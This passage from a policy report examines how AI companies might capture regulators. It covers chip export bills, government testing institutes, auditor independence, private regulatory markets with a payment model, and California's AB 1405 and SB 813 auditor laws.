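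| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and similar chips to China; limit remote access | In the package |
| Chip Security Act | Require tracking of exported chips | In the package |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chip-making equipment, then extend US controls abroad if needed | In the package |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license rented computing power | Passed the House; a November rule covers some of the same ground |

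It is unclear how long the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban Blackwell-class chips. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version with a permanent ban. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, so a ban that starts with Blackwell might let the administration decide whether to allow H200 sales. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and the bill would make it harder for him or a later president to change that policy.

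Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act. Equipment makers will need US permission to service restricted machines in China, but will not face an outright ban. One of them, the Dutch company ASML, expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Eastland calls the softening a small win for the industry, but does not say who asked for it.

The decision to include the three bills passes the first part of the three-part test. Anthropic's support is public and OpenAI's is credibly reported, so there is evidence of attempted influence. The decision fails the second part for now because Congress has not passed the package. Even if Congress passes it, the developers will be only one of several possible causes. Mast's committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act almost unanimously in January, and the Senate's version included all three bills while OpenAI was reportedly silent. Owen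 Tedford of the consultancy Beacon Research, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*, attributes the new momentum to the Nvidia scandal.

The package could harm the public if it weakened Chinese developers enough to raise AI prices, or if it sped up China's chip industry enough to shrink the American lead. But it would not ban Chinese models, and Americans could keep using the open-weight ones already published. The realistic alternative is the present system, in which the administration can loosen the controls without a vote in Congress, as it did for the H200. The bills would make it harder for Nvidia to win another exception in private meetings, but also harder for the government to correct a control that backfired.

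## Safeguards against capture and their limits

The year-end defence bill would limit Nvidia's influence by moving decisions out of private meetings. Other safeguards give officials their own experts, make auditors less dependent on the companies they check, or open the drafting of rules to more people. All of them create new bodies or procedures that companies can try to influence.

### Government testing bodies

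A government that can test AI models itself depends less on what developers choose to tell it. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that, a year after launch, the British institute had about £100 million in funding until 2030 and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–25 and around a dozen staff. Both tested models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but had no regulatory powers.

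The US institute's 2024–25 budget of $10 million was less than Meta spent on federal lobbying between April and September 2026, and testing advanced models is expensive. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a reposted news article, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. The institute's entire budget would have covered that expense for 25 such investigations, with nothing left for salaries. OpenAI, the company under investigation, gave METR the access for free and so covered one of the main costs of the investigation.

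An institute without legal powers has to ask for access, so the developer can decide which version of a model the testers see, for how long, and whether they may switch off its safeguards. Testers who publish an embarrassing result may get less access next time, and knowing this could make them cautious even if the company never threatens them. Araujo and colleagues report that critics worried the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

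A legal right of access would make regulators much less dependent on the companies they oversee. The EU's AI Office has this right and can fine companies, but such powers give companies more reason to capture the body that holds them. Companies can hire a regulator's best testers, or persuade ministers to cut its budget or make it promote the national AI industry. A fixed budget over several years and a duty to publish results would make such pressure harder to apply, or at least easier to notice.

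### When the audited company pays the auditor

Auditors can publish information that a company would rather keep private. But if the company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million a year and expects to keep a satisfied client for five years. If the client leaves after a critical first report, the auditor loses $8 million in future fees, even though its fee for that report did not depend on the result.

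Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a new way of assigning and paying auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year field experiment, they assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

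The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires and checks them. Because it changed assignment, payment and checking together, it does not show how much each contributed. AI regulators could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney. With only a few qualified AI auditors, random assignment might also send a developer the same firm year after year.

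A central fund can itself become a target of capture. The companies that pay most into it will want a say in who manages it and which auditors qualify. The agency in charge could also become too close to the auditors, who would gain from rules that require more audits than the public needs.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking safety. Unlike in self-regulation, they would answer to the government. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which is a reason to examine the design carefully but not evidence against it.

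Competition among private regulators would mainly block capture through the industry's control of information, since each regulator would collect data that officials could compare. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) adds that regulators would have a reason to expose a competitor that won clients by being lenient. It also acknowledges that the system puts another layer between government and industry and works only if governments are willing to regulate the private regulators. Governments would need more technical expertise to do this, although their shortage of it is one of the main reasons for the proposal.

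How the government pays regulators matters a great deal. In the model by Bova and colleagues, a private regulator can invest in good tests or do almost nothing, and companies see which it has chosen before they decide how careful to be. The table shows what a regulator earns when good testing costs 1 and the government's payment is 1.2. In this example, a poor regulator detects nothing, and companies take precautions only if the regulator is good.

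| Government payment | Good regulator earns | Poor regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 whatever happens | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2, withdrawn if the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat payment favours the poor regulator, which gets the same money without the expense. A bounty does too, since a good regulator leaves itself nothing to catch. Bova and colleagues expect regulators paid this way to grow complacent and overlook new risks, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2007–8 financial crisis. Only the third method makes good testing pay. Let *g* be the payment, *k* the extra cost of good testing and *p* the chance that a poor regulator detects an unsafe company. Good testing then pays if

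*g* > *k* / (1 − *p*²)

The chance is squared because the model has two competing companies and the regulator keeps its money only if it catches both. With *k* equal to 1, the payment must exceed 1 if a poor regulator never detects unsafe companies, and 1.33 if it detects half of them.

This assumes that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something. Suppose instead that it finds out with probability *d*, and that a poor regulator still catches nothing. The poor regulator then expects to keep *g* × (1 − *d*), so good testing pays only if

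*g* > *k* / *d*

If officials discover one miss in four, the payment has to be more than four times the cost of good testing. A government with few experts would discover fewer misses, so it would have to pay much more for honest regulators, and it might not be able to tell whether they were honest.

The model also compares private regulators with a government agency that is equally good at detecting unsafe companies. The agency prevents more unsafe conduct but also slows companies when, by the model's measure, speed is worth the risk. That result depends on assuming that the agency always works at full effort, while private regulators stop investing when it is unprofitable. A real agency could also set priorities. Bova and colleagues find that excessive regulation is no longer an important concern if an AI disaster would greatly harm people outside the industry.

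They discuss capture but do not model it. They expect AI companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably, which could cancel out the government's incentive. A large developer might also buy a promising regulator, or large regulators might buy the small ones until little competition remained.

### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that partly apply these ideas. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, as saying that industry should not "simply grade its own homework". Despite the headline, neither law requires developers to be audited.

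AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. From 2029, anyone who conducts such audits must register with the state's Government Operations Agency, and members of the public can report misconduct. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client company within the previous 12 months.

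SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organisations. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires them to be free of the audited company's control and to report funding changes each year. The agency must write procedures for suspending those with conflicts of interest. Verification organisations may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a good report, but the company can still choose its assessor and replace it the following year, so the auditor in the earlier example would still risk losing $8 million.

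Both bills changed considerably before they passed.

| Issue | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813: legal protection for developers | Certification gives a defence against certain lawsuits | A court may consider an audit, but it does not settle the case |
| SB 813: public body in charge | A new AI standards and safety commission | The existing Government Operations Agency |
| AB 1405: auditors taking jobs with a client | Barred for 12 months after the audit | Barred during the audit |
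| AB 1405: start of registration | January 2027 | January 2029 |

The first row is based on the law firm Pillsbury's description of the original SB 813, and the second on the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The other rows come from the legislature's digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

The California Senate Rules Committee names the organisation Fathom as the source of SB 813. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he proposed that developers who accept private oversight should be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Losing that protection was a setback for developers, because a certificate that blocked lawsuits would have been very valuable to them. It would also have given them a strong reason to seek out a lenient certifier.

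The change to AB 1405 went the other way. The California State Assembly's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an early version of the bill, shows the original 12-month bar. The final law shortened the bar, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job with a client within days of finishing a favourable report. The law also bans audits by anyone with an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which might cover an auditor who already had an informal promise of a job. The drafts do not show who asked for the shorter bar, so the change meets the second part of the three-part test but not the first.

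Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to put them into effect sooner. The criteria for verification organisations are now due by May 2027. Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 as dates for the registry. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier developers and on a government-verified way to shut down a model. Funding could be a problem. The agency told the legislature that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

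The state also needs people with the expertise to set the criteria. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to write a standard that suits only itself, but the companies may still agree on one that is easy to meet. The agency can also consult auditors, and existing audit firms could gain from criteria that keep out new ones. The law requires the agency to report the working groups' findings to the legislature, and the report would be more useful if it included who made each proposal.

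### What the companies' support shows

OpenAI announced its support for both laws on the day Newsom signed them, according to *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. It also asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it thought California's standards would differ from the national and international ones still under development.

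OpenAI announced its support too late to affect the legislature's vote, though it may have supported the bills privately before then. The announcement also committed the company to very little, because it does not have to hire an auditor. If it does hire one, the audit may help its defence in a lawsuit. The support is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI welcomes outside scrutiny, and it is not evidence that the company weakened the laws.

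Anthropic has supported outside audits for longer. Like OpenAI, it can afford them more easily than a small competitor can. This advantage matters little while audits are voluntary, but courts, insurers and large customers might come to expect them. A start-up without an audit could then lose business even though no law required one.

What the two companies do next will be better evidence than their endorsements. A developer would be accepting real damage to its own interests if it hired a demanding verifier, gave it full access and published an unfavourable report. If it instead chose a narrow audit and used it mainly in court, it would be getting legal protection while giving up little.

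### Opening up the drafting of rules

Procedural safeguards mostly limit private access to the people who write the rules. Legislatures and agencies could publish every request for specific wording, who made it, and how the official responded. Researchers could compare the requests in Anthropic's public letter on SB 1047 with the final bill line by line, but nobody outside government can say who shortened AB 1405's job ban. Because a company can also make its request by phone or through a trade association, a disclosure rule would have to cover calls and meetings and require associations to name the members behind a request.

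Cooling-off periods weaken officials' incentive to favor firms that might later hire them. US law already limits lobbying by some former officials, but it mostly leaves them free to advise colleagues who lobby. A stricter rule could also ban such advice on matters an official had worked on. A long ban would make it harder to recruit government AI testers, though, because they often come from the industry and expect to return. Paying them during the ban would help. If a tester could earn $400,000 a year in industry, paying half that salary during a one-year ban would cost the government $200,000 for each person who leaves.

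Funding for public-interest groups would help them take part in technical discussions that companies can afford to attend with several specialists. The groups left out of the EU's workshops for model developers would have benefited from an invitation, and also from money to hire people who could argue about test methods. However, whoever distributes the money may choose agreeable recipients, and groups with company funding may present themselves as independent. Multi-year grants from a panel that does not write the rules, with full disclosure of other funding, would reduce both problems.

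Regular reviews keep a rule from going out of date. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria for verifiers as technology and standards change. A compute threshold also needs regular review, because it can end up covering small companies or missing dangerous models. But every review is another chance to lobby, and companies with permanent policy staff will take part in every one. The July text of the FRONTIER Act made this worse by letting officials raise thresholds but not lower them. A fairer rule would allow changes in either direction and require officials to publish the evidence for each one.

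### Metcalf's case for caution

In the abstract of his article, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Metcalf warns that powerful organisations may use AI safety rules to "unjustly enrich themselves", and he criticises several proposed remedies. Dickinson cites him for the view that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These conditions persist when a government creates a testing institute or licenses auditors, and each is a serious objection to at least one safeguard.

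Fast-changing technology can make an auditor's methods obsolete soon after the state approves them. Frequent reviews and competition between private regulators partly address this, but each review needs experts. The information gap between developers and their overseers most affects testing institutes that have no legal right to see models. Giving them that right would narrow the gap but not close it, because a developer would still know its own system better and could choose how to explain it.

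The hardest problem is that resources are concentrated in large developers, which can outbid governments for staff, fund research and provide the computing power that evaluators need. Public money can replace some of this, but even the British institute's budget is small compared with the cost of training a single frontier model. A small verification industry with a handful of rich clients will depend on them to some extent, regardless of its rules.

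These objections do not show that the public would be better off without safeguards. In Gujarat, auditors had a strong reason to please their clients, yet changing who hired and checked them made a measurable difference. The definition of capture that Metcalf uses also covers institutions with political power, so his warning applies to agencies and auditors as well as AI companies. That is a good reason to give no single body the power to write the standards, choose the auditors and judge the results.

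### Matching safeguards to the two kinds of capture

A safeguard that stops companies from weakening rules may do nothing to stop them from using strict rules against competitors.

| Safeguard | Against rules that are too weak | Against rules that exclude competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Strong if the law guarantees access | Can show that a small developer's model is low-risk |
| Independent audits | Strong if they are mandatory | None, and the cost may weigh more on small firms |
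| Licensed private regulators | Depends on government oversight | Competition may lower costs, but large developers may be able to buy influence |
| Publication of drafting requests | Exposes attempts to weaken a rule | Exposes attempts to burden competitors |
| Cooling-off periods | Useful if they also cover advice | Useful for the same reason |
| Funded participation | Useful if safety and consumer groups get the money | Useful only if small and open-weight developers also have a voice |
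| Threshold reviews | Can bring in dangerous models the rule misses | Can release small firms the rule was never meant to cover |

A federal floor prevents states from setting weaker rules, but they can still add rules that small developers struggle to meet. Publishing requests is the easiest measure that helps against both kinds of capture, although it reveals influence without stopping it.

Some conflicts between the two aims depend on who pays. Suppose ten developers each need an audit that costs $2 million. If each pays for its own, a company with revenue of $1 billion spends 0.2 per cent of it, while one with $50 billion spends 0.004 per cent. If a public agency assigns the auditors and charges the companies in proportion to revenue, the total is still $20 million. If their combined revenue is $200 billion, each pays 0.01 per cent of its own, which is $100,000 for the smaller company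 and $5 million for the larger. Auditors then don't depend on their clients for work, and the audit is no longer a heavier burden for challengers. The largest companies would pay most of the bill, so the law should also keep them from choosing who runs the agency.
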